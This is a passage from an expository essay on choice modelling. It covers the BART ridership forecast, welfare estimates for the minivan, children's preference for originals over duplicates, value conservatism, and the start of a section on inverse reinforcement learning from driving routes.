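| Driving alone | 53.2% | 59.5% | 55.8% | 59.9% |
| Carpool | 21.0% | 21.6% | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| Bus | 13.6% | 12.1% | 14.9% | 12.2% |
| BART | 12.3% | 6.8% | 6.3% | 6.2% |

The full model predicted that 7.5% of commuters would walk to BART, and 0.6% did. Train therefore removed the four people who had walked to BART from the sample, removed that option for everyone else, and recalculated the shares. He said this was a test of how the model performed without the option it had predicted worst. McFadden's article gives the recalculated figures without this qualification. Before the removal, the model's 12.3% forecast for BART was closer to the official forecast than to the actual figure.

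The sample was also small. Train's percentages imply that it contained 635 people, of whom 43 took BART. Excluding the four walkers, the model predicted 40 BART passengers and there were 39. Sampling error alone gives the observed 6.2% a margin of about two percentage points either way. That is narrow enough to show that 12.3% was wrong, but a match to within a tenth of a point was partly luck.

### Looking for the error

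Train considered three explanations. The first was the logit rule, under which the ratio between two options' probabilities stays the same whatever other options are available. This property lets a forecaster add BART without estimating the model again, but it also means that BART reduces a commuter's probabilities of driving and of taking the bus by the same proportion. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that this is unlikely when a new option is a close substitute for an old one. We would expect BART to attract a larger share of bus riders than of drivers, and a model that ignores this will predict too much public transport use overall.

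To test this, Train fitted two models in which commuters first choose between driving alone, sharing a car and public transport, and then choose a kind of public transport. The original model had overpredicted the use of public transport by 37%. The new models overpredicted it by 35% and 22%, so the logit rule was at most part of the problem.

The second explanation was that walking to BART differed from walking to a bus in some way the model had missed. Train refitted the model to choices made after BART opened and checked whether commuters weighted riding, walking, waiting to change and the gap between services differently when the vehicle was a train. He found no significant differences in these weights. But the constant for BART reached on foot, which he had previously set to zero because that was the value for the bus, was significantly negative.

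By a rough calculation that treats all commuters as alike, cutting the predicted share from 7.5% to 0.6% would take a constant of about −2.55, equivalent to 37 extra minutes of walking a day. With that constant, the commuter in the earlier example would choose BART over the bus about one time in sixteen instead of nearly half the time.

So the weights seem to have carried over from the bus to the train better than the constant did. This supports the general-value reading less than it may appear to, because moderate differences in the weights could easily go undetected in a sample with so few BART passengers.

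Train's third explanation was bad data. The team had built its 1975 bus network by taking a plan for 1980 and removing the lines that didn't exist yet, but they hadn't lengthened the walks to the stops that remained. The average walk to a bus was 1.78 times as long in the pre-BART data as in the post-BART data, though the bus system had changed little. Understating the walks makes the bus look too attractive, which could explain why the model overpredicted bus use even after Train removed the walkers. The bad data can't easily explain the error about walking to BART, since planners knew fairly accurately where the stations would be. Train called his conclusions tentative because the team was still recalculating the data by hand.

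### Right for the wrong reasons

McFadden acknowledged that the team was, to some extent, "right for the wrong reasons". He said they had overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport, and so underestimated how much BART would depend on passengers arriving by car or bus. They had also overestimated how many people would take the bus once BART was running.

If commuters were less willing to walk than the model assumed, the natural correction is to change the weight on walking, but Train's tests suggested that the constant was wrong. The two corrections make different predictions for a commuter who lives across the road from a station. If only the weight was wrong, the model should have been nearly right about her, since she hardly has to walk, but if the constant was wrong, the model overestimated her chance of taking BART as badly as it did for someone living fifteen minutes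 away. The difference matters to a city deciding whether to build flats beside its stations. The total share of commuters who took BART can't show which correction is right, though McFadden was writing 25 years after the project and may have had later analyses in mind.

The total, like the tea shopper's purchases, constrains only the sum of the constant and the weighted attributes. Suppose two models both predict that 6.3% of commuters will take BART, or log-odds of −2.7. In the first, the constant is zero and the whole −2.7 comes from BART's disadvantages in time, cost and walking. In the second, half comes from the constant and half from those disadvantages. If BART then halves the disadvantages, the first model predicts a share of 21% and the second 12%. An accurate forecast of 6.3% supports both models equally, though it counts against any model that predicted 15%. It is also good enough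 for deciding how many trains to buy if nothing else is going to change.

Planners also need to know how passengers will reach the stations. The full forecast predicted that 61% of BART passengers would arrive on foot and 32% by car, but among the 43 people who actually took BART, 9% arrived on foot and 77% by car. Station car parks based on the forecast would have been far too small, even if the predicted total had been exactly right. The version without walkers did better on this. It predicted that 5.3% of commuters would drive to BART and 1.1% would take a bus to it, and the actual figures were 5.2% and 1.0%. Two of the three borrowed constants therefore seem to have worked.

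### Later tests of the weights

Another analysis of the Bay Area before and after BART, *Further evidence on the temporal stability of disaggregate travel demand models*, describes the evidence on whether such models transfer as inconclusive, but it found that the weights estimated before BART still held afterwards. Once updated to reflect BART's presence, the model generally predicted about as accurately as one estimated afresh on the later data. This is consistent with Train's finding that the weights transferred fairly well and that the main difficulty was with what was specific to BART.

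A more recent test comes from Amsterdam, where a new metro line opened in July 2018. *Validation of a multi-modal transit route choice model using smartcard data* (2024) used card records from before the opening to predict how passengers would travel afterwards, a check that forecasters seldom make, according to the study. Predictions became much worse when the model used the same travel attributes for every mode of transport instead of separate ones for each. The EPFL exercise had a similar result with Swiss travel data. Amsterdam already had a metro, so the researchers could learn from existing trips how passengers valued metro travel. McFadden's team had no such data for BART, and the Amsterdam result suggests that this is a serious handicap.

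The Amsterdam model made larger errors for individual routes than for broader patterns of travel. The researchers thought this was partly because of their assumptions about which routes passengers considered. A version that allowed for overlap between routes fitted the old journeys better but was not clearly better at predicting the new ones, so a forecaster can't rely on fit to past journeys to choose the model that will best predict new ones.

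Forecasters can learn something about a new option's constant by asking people what they would choose if it existed. A commuter who says she would still take the bus when BART is faster, cheaper and just as close gives the forecaster a reason to lower BART's constant before the railway opens. McFadden thought that carefully designed questions of this kind had greatly improved forecasts for new products since the 1970s. Combining the answers with real choices creates other difficulties, and *On Fitting Mode Specific Constants in the Presence of New Options* (2006) deals with how to set the constants when a model uses both.

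## Measuring what buyers gained from the minivan

McFadden's team had to forecast how many people would ride BART, but once a new option is on sale, an analyst can count its buyers. The count doesn't show how much better off the option made them. In 1984 the American carmaker Chrysler introduced the minivan, a tall, box-shaped family vehicle with front-wheel drive, and sold 170,000 in the first year. How much each buyer gained depended on how strongly they preferred the minivan to their next-best choice, such as a station wagon.

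Economists measure the gain as the sum of money that would leave a buyer as well off without the minivan as with it. That sum depends on her second choice, which sales figures don't record, so the analyst has to infer it from a model. Diewert and Feenstra (2019) explain in *Estimating the Benefits of New Products* that statistical agencies face a related problem when they calculate price indexes, because shops keep adding and dropping products.

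### A random liking for every product

In the standard logit model, the part of utility that the analyst cannot observe is a separate random draw for each person and each product, unrelated to the product's attributes. Berry and Pakes (2007), in *The Pure Characteristics Demand Model*, interpret these draws as "tastes for products", in contrast to tastes for characteristics. Option constants represent a liking for a product that everyone shares, but even if they are all zero, the draws still give each person preferences for particular products that don't depend on the products' attributes.

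A standard example shows the effect on predicted shares. Suppose commuters choose between a car and a red bus that are equally attractive apart from the random draws, so half choose each. The bus company then adds a blue bus with the same route, speed and fare. All three options have equal utility apart from the draws, so the logit rule gives each a share of 1/3. We would expect the car to keep its half and the two buses to split the other half. But the model gives every commuter a fresh draw for the blue bus, and for one driver in three that draw is high enough to make them switch from the car.

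The draws also make a longer menu more valuable, whatever is on it. Under the logit rule, the expected utility of a person's best option is, apart from a fixed amount,

$$\ln \sum_j e^{U_j}$$

If the menu has $n$ identical products with utility $U$, this equals $U + \ln n$. Going from one product to ten adds $\ln 10$, or about 2.3, even though the nine new products are copies of the first. With the tea shop's weight of 1.1 per pound, nine extra copies of a tea would be worth about £2.10 to the shopper each time she bought a packet. Going from ten copies to a hundred would add another £2.10, and so on without limit.

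Bajari and Benkard (2003) also show, in *Discrete Choice Models as Structural Models of Demand*, that if the number of products grows while the parameters stay fixed, nearly everyone eventually buys something, because even a person who dislikes breakfast cereal will get a high enough draw for one of the cereals. Prices stay above cost, too, however many sellers compete. If ten rival sellers offered the same tea and every shopper bought one packet, the logit model with a weight on price of 1.1 per pound would predict that each seller charged about £1 above cost. With a thousand sellers, the markup would still be 91p.

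### A gain that hardly depends on the minivan

*Quantifying the Benefits of New Products* (Petrin 2002) estimated the minivan's value to buyers using the sales, prices and attributes of new vehicles in the United States from 1981 to 1993. According to Petrin's logit model, the average minivan buyer in 1984 gained $7,414 from a vehicle that sold for $8,722, and so would have paid over $16,000 for it. The model also implied that one buyer in ten would have needed at least $20,000 to give it up. Petrin found this hard to believe when so many other vehicles cost much less. He also noted that if buyers had valued the minivan this highly, Chrysler would probably not have maximised its profits by setting so low a price.

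The logit formula explains where the figure comes from. If a share $s$ of people choose a product, removing it lowers expected utility by $-\ln(1-s)$, averaged over everyone. Only the people who chose it lose anything, so with a weight $w$ on money, their average loss is

$$\frac{-\ln(1-s)}{s\,w}$$

When $s$ is small, this is very close to $1/w$. Petrin's estimate of $w$ was about 0.13 per thousand dollars, which gives $7,700, close to his figure, which also accounts for changes in the prices of other vehicles. The minivan's attributes don't appear in the formula, so the same model would give about the same average gain for buyers of any other vehicle with a small share, even a near copy of one already on sale.

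Petrin also fitted a simpler logit model that didn't correct for attributes missing from the data. Expensive cars tend to have good features that the analyst hasn't recorded, and people who pay for those features seem not to mind high prices. In the simpler model, the weight on price was only 0.07 and the estimated gain was $13,652. Correcting for the missing features nearly doubled the weight and so nearly halved the gain.

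He then split the average gain in each of his four models into a part from the minivan's attributes and a part from the random draws, comparing the minivan with each buyer's second choice:

| Model | Average gain | From attributes | From random draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple logit | $13,652 | −$81,469 | $95,121 |
| Logit, corrected for missing features | $7,414 | −$44,249 | $51,663 |
| Individual attribute weights | $3,171 | −$820 | $3,991 |
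| Individual attribute weights and survey data | $1,247 | $851 | $396 |

The two logit models produce huge figures because of the second choices they assume. If a buyer's first choice disappears, her most likely second choice under the logit rule is whatever is most popular overall, regardless of its attributes. Most households buy no new vehicle in a given year, so the models predict that a minivan buyer's usual second choice is to buy nothing. Because far fewer households bought a minivan than bought nothing, the models imply that the minivan's attributes were very unattractive and that the few people who bought one had an enormous personal liking for it.

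The sales record suggests a different second choice, the station wagon. Between 1984 and 1993, minivans rose from 1.6% to 9.9% of new vehicle sales while station wagons fell from 8.9% to 3.0%, and their combined share stayed fairly constant. We would expect this if families wanted something that both kinds of vehicle offered. In the early 1970s, Ford's managers gave little support to a proposal for a vehicle like the minivan because they worried it might take sales from their wagons.

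### What family size added

In Petrin's two richer models, each person has her own weight on each attribute, so someone who values space in one vehicle also values it in another. To show how sales could reveal such tastes, he gives an example in which two roomy cars and a cramped one, otherwise identical, each have a third of the market. In a second market, one of the roomy cars is missing. If the people who would have bought it want space, they will choose the other roomy car, which will then have two-thirds of sales. If their tastes have nothing to do with space, they will divide evenly between the remaining cars, and each will have half.

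National sales figures contain little variation of this kind. With those figures alone, the model with individual weights gave an average gain of $3,171, and the random draws still accounted for more than all of it. None of the model's eight estimates for family vehicles was larger than its own standard error. The model also implied that minivan buyers had an average income of $99,018, compared with $39,476 in a household survey.

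That survey, the Consumer Expenditure Survey, provided the data that changed the result. For 1987 to 1992 it recorded 2,660 purchases of new vehicles, including 120 minivans and 63 station wagons. Minivan buyers' households averaged 3.86 people, compared with 3.17 for wagon buyers and 2.58 for the whole country. Petrin required his model to reproduce these averages for buyers, as well as their typical ages and the rates at which households in three income groups bought new vehicles.

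If taste for minivans were random, minivan buyers would have families of average size. To match the larger families in the survey, the model has to link taste for minivans to family size, and these large families also tend to like wagons. A family that loses its minivan then has a good second choice, so it needs less compensation. The estimated average gain falls to $1,247, about a sixth of the logit estimate. For 170,000 buyers, the total is about $210 million instead of $1.26 billion.

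Petrin preferred this estimate, with good reason given the survey, but it depends on only 120 minivan purchases, none of them from 1984. The $851 from attributes also does not come entirely from general values, because he included in it a separate constant for each vehicle to represent whatever his data left out.

### Leaving the product term out

Berry and Pakes took the further step of removing the random draws altogether. In their *pure characteristics model*, the utility of product $j$ to person $i$ is

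$$U_{ij} = \sum_k \beta_{ik}\,x_{jk} - \alpha_i\,p_j + \xi_j$$

Here $x_{jk}$ is the amount of attribute $k$ in product $j$, $\beta_{ik}$ is person $i$'s weight on that attribute, $p_j$ is the price and $\alpha_i$ is their weight on money. The term $\xi_j$ is a single number for the quality that the analyst can't observe. It works like an option constant, since everyone values it equally. People differ only in their weights, so nobody has a private liking for a particular product. This makes the model close to Lancaster's theory.

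In this model, every commuter values the blue bus and the red one equally, so adding the blue bus makes no driver switch to the bus, and nine extra copies of a tea are worth nothing. A new product benefits people only if its attributes differ from those already available, and the benefit shrinks as products fill the gaps. Nobody buys a product that costs more than another and is worse in every respect, whereas the logit model would still predict some buyers for it.

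Berry and Pakes tried to use data to choose between the two models. They multiplied the random draws by a number $\sigma$, which is 1 in the standard model and approaches 0 in the pure characteristics model, and then estimated $\sigma$. They tested the method on a simulated market with an average of 100 products a year, in which the true $\sigma$ was 0. The method estimated $1/\sigma$ at 0.93, which puts $\sigma$ at about 1.07, but the standard error of 6.7 on $1/\sigma$ shows that the data hardly constrained the estimate. The fitted model therefore included large private likings that didn't exist. It predicted that a 1% rise in the price of the cheapest product would cut its sales by 1.8%, when the correct figure was 11%.

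Yet the same fitted model was nearly right about welfare. It estimated that better products and lower prices over three years had benefited the average person by $259, and the true figure was $266. Berry and Pakes explain that the model had to match the sales data, so it offset the extra private likings by rating the products lower. This was only one simulated market, but it shows that a model with tastes for products doesn't always exaggerate gains. The simulated data included sales both before and after the change, whereas Petrin had no sales figures for a 1984 without minivans. The lower ratings may offset the extra likings less reliably when an analyst has to predict what people would choose from a set of products they never faced.

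### A correction for crowding

Ackerberg and Rysman (2002), in *Unobserved Product Differentiation in Discrete Choice Models*, thought the pure characteristics model might err in the opposite direction, because it leaves little room for a new product to differ from the others in unrecorded ways. They proposed a compromise that keeps the random draws but estimates how much variety each additional product adds.

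In a simple version of their first correction, the analyst subtracts $g \ln n$ from the utility of every product on a menu of $n$ products. The expected utility from $n$ identical products is then

$$U + (1-g)\ln n$$

If $g$ is 0, going from one product to ten adds 2.3, as in the standard model. If $g$ is 0.5, it adds 1.15, and if $g$ is 1, it adds nothing. The analyst estimates $g$ by comparing markets with different numbers of products.

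Ackerberg and Rysman justify the correction with an example about burger restaurants. A town has two outlets of the same chain, which together attract half of all diners. A second chain takes over one of the outlets, and each chain now attracts a quarter. Since the new chain brought in no extra customers, a nested logit model with the chains in one group and the alternatives in another will imply that diners see no difference between the chains. It will predict that a tiny price cut at one would win all the other's customers. But if people go to the nearest outlet, a price cut will win only some of them. They are attached to a location, and the number of locations hasn't changed. The first correction allows for this by letting new products take outlets away from old ones.

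Their second correction makes the random draws smaller when there are more products. They suggest that early breakfast cereals differed in important ways, such as taste and healthiness, while some later ones may differ only in the colours on the box.

Ackerberg and Rysman applied both corrections to data on how often American households used 428 Yellow Pages directories, printed listings of local businesses. In the standard logit model, going from one directory to eight raised welfare by over 400%. The first correction reduced this to 145% and the second to 109%. A smaller gain makes sense, since several directories for one area contain much the same information, but the exact figures are uncertain, partly because only about 0.4% of people had six or more directories. Both corrected models also implied that some additional directories made people worse off, which they attributed to how loosely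 they had specified the corrections. The estimates for the first correction had standard errors of about 1, larger than any of the estimates. The evidence for the second was much stronger and indicated that the random draws were only about a third as large where people had more than one directory.

### The case for keeping a product term

Analysts never observe every attribute. Chrysler stayed ahead of its rivals partly by adding a second sliding door, but Petrin's data on power, size, fuel economy and other features didn't include doors. The product term at least lets the model account for families who chose a minivan for its doors. Without that term, a single $\xi_j$ represents every missing attribute, as if all buyers valued the doors equally.

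The term also protects the analyst from errors in the data. If the pure characteristics model implies that nobody would buy a certain product, a single purchase recorded by mistake can distort all the estimates, however many correct records there are. *Discrete choice models with multiple unobserved choice characteristics* argues for keeping the random draws for this reason. It adds that keeping them loses little, because a model with very small draws comes close to one with none. However, Berry and Pakes's simulation shows that the size of the draws can be hard to estimate.

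The term also makes estimation easier, because the logit formula gives every product a positive share that changes smoothly with the parameters. In a five-product example, Berry and Pakes's most accurate method for the pure characteristics model took about fifty times as long as the standard calculation. The pure model needs fewer simulated consumers, which offsets part of the extra time.

Bajari and Benkard suggest that the random draws may partly represent what buyers don't know. When they left the draws out of a model that assumed buyers knew about every product, demand appeared too sensitive to price. If a commuter takes the blue bus because she hasn't heard of the red one, her choice doesn't show that she likes blue buses, and counting her draw as a benefit would overstate what she gained. An analyst who keeps the draws for this reason would have to calculate welfare differently.

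As a practical check, Berry and Pakes recommend estimating the model with tastes for individual products, then recalculating its predictions without those tastes. They also hoped that the two models would give upper and lower limits for the effect of unobserved differences between products. The model with these tastes adds a new dimension of taste for every product, while the model without them allows only one unobserved quality, which everyone values alike.

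## Refusing a perfect duplicate of a loved object

The strongest case for the object-specific reading is a small child who insists on taking her own teddy bear to bed when offered a perfect duplicate. If the copy matches her bear in every attribute, no attribute weight can explain her choice. Commuters, by contrast, don't care which of two buses they board if the buses differ only in color, so a model that gives some of them a private liking for the blue one seems wrong.

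### The copying machine

The psychologists Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom used a conjuring trick to set up this choice, and reported the results in *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (2008). Parents brought children aged three to six to a laboratory, along with the child's "attachment object", such as a blanket or soft toy. Thomas explains in *Does childhood toys carry the same value?* (2018) that the child had to sleep with the object regularly and to have had it for at least a third of their life. Children without such an object brought a toy or doll they liked.

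An experimenter showed each child a "copying machine" made of two boxes. The experimenter put a green block in one box, shut the doors and turned some knobs. The boxes buzzed, and when the doors opened, each box held a green block, because an accomplice had slipped in a second one from behind a screen. The experimenter then asked to copy the child's own object and, if the child agreed, asked which of the two the child wanted to keep.

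| | Ordinary toy | Attachment object |
|---|---|---|
| Refused to let the machine copy it | None | 4 of 22 children |
| Let the machine copy it, then chose the "copy" | Almost two-thirds | 5 of the other 18 |
| Let the machine copy it, then chose the original | Just over a third | 13 of the other 18 |

The machine never copied the children's toys. Whether they asked for the original or the copy, they went home with the toy they had brought, and the experimenters showed them the trick at the end. The children could not have been reacting to flaws in a copy, so their choices depended on what they believed about copies.

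The numbers are small, and the accounts differ slightly. In the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*, Hood said a quarter of the children refused, although four in 22 is 18%. If the other 18 had chosen at random, there would have been about a one in twenty chance that 13 or more wanted the original. The contrast with children who had ordinary toys is better evidence, because most of them preferred the copy.

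In the choice equation, the bear and its copy have the same amount of every attribute. Whatever weight the child puts on softness or colour, those terms cancel and only the option constants remain:

$$U_{\text{bear}} - U_{\text{copy}} = c_{\text{bear}} - c_{\text{copy}}$$

The odds of 13 to 5 in favour of a loved original give log-odds of 0.96. For ordinary toys, the odds were nearly two to one in favour of the copy, which gives log-odds of a little less than 0.7 for the copy. Attachment therefore seems to add roughly 1.6 to the original's constant, enough to turn even odds into five to one. Some of this difference may reflect other differences between children with and without attachment objects, since the researchers couldn't choose which children would love a toy.

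### What a child might think the copy lacks

The terms cancel only if the child believes that the copy shares every attribute, and Hood doubts that children do. He thinks they believe a loved toy has an "essence" that no machine can copy. Thomas quotes him as saying that people look at such objects "almost as if they have feelings", even though children know that the objects aren't alive.

*Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?* (2012), a later experiment with a hamster, supports his view. Its results fit the idea that young children distinguish some mental properties from physical ones, and so might expect a machine to copy an animal's body without copying everything in its mind. A girl who half believes that her bear knows her may expect that the copy won't. She would then be choosing the bear because she thinks it knows her, an attribute the experimenter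 didn't record. That attribute would raise the bear's constant, just as unrecorded strength raised the constant for a tea.

Hood and Bloom's own conclusion allows for this. They wrote that children's attachments are independent of any *perceptible* properties, which leaves open imperceptible ones.

### The Queen's goblet

In their second experiment, Hood and Bloom put a metal goblet in the machine. They told six-year-olds that it was special, either because it was made of silver or because it had once belonged to Queen Elizabeth II. The children thought a copy of the silver goblet was worth as much as the original, but they often valued the royal goblet more than its copy.

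Unlike the result about toys, this one supports the general-value reading. The children had never seen the goblet before, so they had no attachment to it. They valued it because it had belonged to the Queen, and they would presumably have valued her teapot for the same reason.

Later work suggests that children weigh an object's history against its other attributes. In *Investigating children's valuation of authentic and inauthentic objects*, 67 children aged 5 to 11 gave objects either one gold star or five. They rated famous heroes' belongings made of cheap materials as highly as similar things made of expensive materials that had belonged to nobody famous. They also rated attractive things lower if the owner was a famous villain, such as Cruella de Vil, than if the owner wasn't famous. Rarity alone can't explain the lower ratings, because a villain's coat is as rare as a hero's.

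Adults seem to care about similar facts. Five experiments in *Art and authenticity* traced the value of original artworks largely to the artist's performance in making them and physical contact with them. Replying to an essay by Bloom, Hood considered the rival explanation that people react to a famous person's possessions only because of the associations they call up. He suspects that most people would find it more offensive to hold a cookbook that Hitler had used than a biography describing his crimes, although the biography should call up worse associations. This is a thought experiment, but it suggests a way to test whether people are reacting to contact.

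### Cohen's defence of keeping things

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) argued that someone who refuses a replacement may be right to do so. He defended a bias towards keeping what has value, even when something of greater value could take its place. A person can value something as the particular valuable thing it is, not only for the value it contains. She can also value it because of its special relation to her. Cohen added more briefly that people should accept some things as given instead of trying to shape everything.

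The child's attachment to the bear is an example of what Cohen called personal valuing. According to the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, Cohen was mostly concerned with particular value, which doesn't require a special relation between the object and the person who values it.

Suppose a college has an old hall worth 10, and an architect offers to replace it with one worth 11, which everybody agrees is slightly finer. Someone who cares only about total value would accept, since the college gains 1. Cohen's conservative counts the destruction of the old hall as a loss that the new hall doesn't cancel. Her bias toward keeping the old hall isn't absolute, so she might agree if the new one were worth 14.

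She turns down the finer hall, the 11, to keep the existing one, but she would have kept the finer hall if it had stood there first. An observer who explains her refusal by a liking for the existing hall, and so gives each building a fixed value, can't predict both choices. An observer who gives weight to whether something already exists and is valuable can, and can also predict that she will want to keep old churches and old trees. She values the hall as a particular thing, but her habit of valuing things in this way is general.

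Critics of Cohen have made a similar point about his examples. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, notes that consequentialists, who judge acts by the value of their results, can count historical significance as valuable for its own sake. If the old hall's history is worth 2, the hall is worth 12 and keeping it produces the most value. But Sass also finds it intuitive that there may be stronger reason to preserve some things than to promote the same kind of value elsewhere. Adding 2 to the hall's value doesn't account for that, because it would count equally in favour of saving this hall and creating another with an equal history.

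Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, defends a different explanation, object-affecting conservatism. As its name suggests, this kind of view is based on how an act affects the object itself. Demolishing the hall is bad for the hall, while declining to build a finer one isn't bad for any object that exists.

A more sceptical critic could say that attachment distorts judgement and that the conservative should take the better hall. Predicting her choices doesn't require settling this, because she will turn down the architect whether or not the critic is right.

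### Making "being the original" an attribute

The simplest way to defend the general-value reading is to add another attribute to the list, "being the original," which the bear has and the copy lacks. A weight of 0.96 on this attribute fits the choices of the 18 children who let the machine copy their attachment objects.

But that weight would have to be the same for every original. The children with ordinary toys also chose between an original and a copy, and most of them took the copy. A single weight can't be positive for bears, negative for ordinary toys and zero for silver goblets.

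Adults don't have one weight for originality either. *Individualism and the Extended-Self* compared how about 30 people in the United States and 30 in India valued originals and identical duplicates. These were the average gaps in favour of the original:

| | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| A celebrity's sweater | 50 points | 11 points |
| A dinosaur bone | 40 points | 28 points |
| A Moon rock | 31 points | 32 points |

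The two countries differed significantly only on the sweater, where the gap among Indian respondents was small enough to be due to chance. To fit these results, an analyst would have to replace "being the original" with narrower attributes, such as "a celebrity wore it" or "it came from the Moon". Other objects can share these attributes, so the explanation is still general. It predicts, for example, that an American who pays extra for a celebrity's sweater will also pay extra for the celebrity's hat.

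If the analyst keeps narrowing the attribute, he eventually reaches "being this very bear". No other object can have that property, so it isn't an attribute as defined here, and its weight would be the same as the bear's option constant.

In *Where do preferences come from?* (2010), the economist Franz Dietrich and the philosopher Christian List present a formal theory in which a person's preferences depend on which properties of the options motivate her. If $S(x)$ is the set of motivating properties that option $x$ has, she prefers $x$ to $y$ when she ranks $S(x)$ above $S(y)$. In *A reason-based theory of rational choice* (2013), Dietrich and List call this ranking of combinations of properties a "weighing relation".

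The theory implies that if two options have the same motivating properties, a person can't prefer one to the other. So a child who prefers her bear to its copy must care about some property that only one of them has. The theory doesn't restrict what that property may be, so an observer can always name one after seeing her choice.

### The last apple

Some properties that an observer would never find by examining the option itself are perfectly reasonable reasons for a choice. The economist Amartya Sen gave the example of a dinner guest who sees one apple left in the fruit basket. She would like it, but she takes nothing. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one. Write $x$ for taking nothing, $y$ for the apple and $z$ for a second apple:

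$$C(\{x, y\}) = x \qquad\qquad C(\{x, y, z\}) = y$$

Here $C$ stands for what she chooses from each menu. She takes $x$ when $y$ is available, then takes $y$ when $x$ is available. This violates the weak axiom of revealed preference. If she chooses this way every time, no fixed liking for the apple can explain her choices.

Her behaviour makes sense once we know that she thinks it rude to take the last apple. Whether taking $y$ is rude depends on the menu, because $y$ is the last apple in the first case and one of two in the second. Sen (1993) concluded in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

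An observer who knows her norm can predict that she will leave the last slice of cake but take a slice if there are two. The general-value reading therefore predicts her choices much better than the object-specific one, as long as an option's attributes can depend on which other options are available. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, explicitly allow such attributes, such as whether an option conforms to a social norm that applies in that context.

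The same pattern of choices can have a different cause. In an older example, a restaurant customer orders chicken when the menu lists only chicken and steak, but orders steak when it also lists frog's legs. She may take the frog's legs as a sign that the kitchen can cook a steak well. An observer who attributed her choice to manners would predict her next order badly.

### A reading that fits everything

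Once the description of an option may include the menu, an observer can explain any set of choices at all. Suppose there are three options, and he sees which one a person takes from every menu of two or more. There are three menus with two options and one with all three, so her choices could form $2 \times 2 \times 2 \times 3 = 24$ different records. With four options, there are 20,736 possible records. The more the observer allows to count as a reason, the more of these he can explain. Leaving out ties and randomness, and assuming that every option has a different price, the numbers are:

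| What may count as a reason | Records explained, three options | Records explained, four options |
|---|---|---|
| Price only | 2 | 2 |
| A fixed liking for each option | 6 | 24 |
| Any property, including the menu | 24 | 20,736 |

If only price counts, the person must always take the cheapest option or always the most expensive. Fixed likings allow any ranking of the options. In the last row, the observer can invent a property for each menu, such as "being the apple in a basket of two", and give it whatever weight fits her choices. Because he can attribute any set of choices to her values this way, the fit is no evidence that his explanation is true. His explanation also doesn't predict what she will choose from a menu she hasn't faced yet.

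The philosopher John Broome discussed how finely we may divide outcomes in Broome (1991), *Weighing goods*. In his example, Maurice would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, which frightens him, and would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences seem circular. Maurice can reply that staying at home after turning down the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome, so his preferences are not circular after all.

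If everyone may divide outcomes in this way, a rule against circular preferences forbids nothing. Broome proposed counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He used this to argue against the view that any coherent set of preferences is rationally acceptable, since requiring coherence excludes nothing until we rule some preferences out as irrational.

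His rule suits a theory of rational choice better than it suits forecasting. Cohen and his critics disagree about whether it is rational to prefer the old hall, so under this rule they would also disagree about whether the two halls count as different outcomes. A forecaster has to count the bear and its copy as different if the child does, whether or not that is rational.

*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* disputes Broome's argument. It argues that standard decision theory assumes the description of a choice already includes everything relevant to the person choosing. The dinner guest can supply that description herself because she knows that she cares about manners. An observer has to infer it from her choices, so the difficulty remains for him.

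Dietrich and List suggest a more practical test. Properties can occur in new combinations, so an observer can use the ones he has identified to predict choices in new situations. The test works only if he chooses the properties before he sees the new choices. If he thinks the guest cares about manners, he can put one slice of cake in front of her and see whether she leaves it. If he thinks a child cares about royal ownership, he can offer her a choice between the Queen's teapot and a copy.

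He has no such test for the bear. Other toys could in principle share the property "having slept beside me for years", but a new toy would take years to acquire it, and no other child's bear has that history with her. The bear and its history with the child are therefore confounded, like the tea and its low price. An observer who thinks she loves this particular bear and one who thinks she loves whatever has shared her bed for years will both predict that she'll refuse any replacement from a shop.

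## Learning a reward from a demonstrated route

A driver's morning route raises the same problem as the child's bear, because choosing a road means choosing everything along it. Suppose a driver could get to work in five minutes on the highway, but she takes Mill Road, which is lined with trees and gets her there in eight. She may be attached to Mill Road itself. She may like trees enough to give up at least three minutes for them. Or she may care about neither and take Mill Road because she drops her son off at school on the way.

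An engineer who wants a car to drive as she would has to decide whether to build in a preference for the routes she chose or for a more general value. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each situation, and a computer searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the reward function from behaviour. Arora and Doshi (2018) define it as modelling another agent's preferences from its observed behaviour, so that nobody has to specify the reward by hand. This is useful because a reward can be hard to specify even for a familiar task. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) remarked that they could drive competently but couldn't confidently write down how a good driver trades off speed, following distance and choice of lane.

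### Too many rewards fit

A *policy* is a rule for what to do in each place. The *value* of a place, $V(s)$, is the total reward a driver can expect from there onwards, with later rewards counting for slightly less. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which rewards make an observed policy the best one available. If reward depends only on the place, the condition, which Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives in a set of lecture slides, is

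$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a^*)\,V(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,V(s')$$

for every place $s$ and every action $a$. Here $a^*$ is the action the driver takes at $s$, and $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to place $s'$. Each turn she makes must lead, on average, to places at least as valuable as any other turn would.

If the reward is zero everywhere, every value is zero and the condition becomes $0 \ge 0$, so any route is consistent with a driver who cares about nothing. Many nonzero rewards also explain the route the driver took. If each minute lowers her reward by 1, a bonus of 3 for Mill Road is just enough to explain her choice, but a bonus of 30 or 3,000 would explain it too. So would bonuses of the same sizes for trees or for reaching the school.

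To choose among these rewards, Ng and Russell looked for the one under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. They also added a penalty that favours rewards that are zero in most places, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. If every place has its own number, this penalty favours a liking for Mill Road over a liking for trees, because a liking for trees requires a bonus on every tree-lined street in town. Ramachandran and Amir instead combined the behaviour with prior knowledge to give each possible reward a probability, so the prior determines how the credit is divided, as it did for the teas.

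### One number per place or one weight per feature
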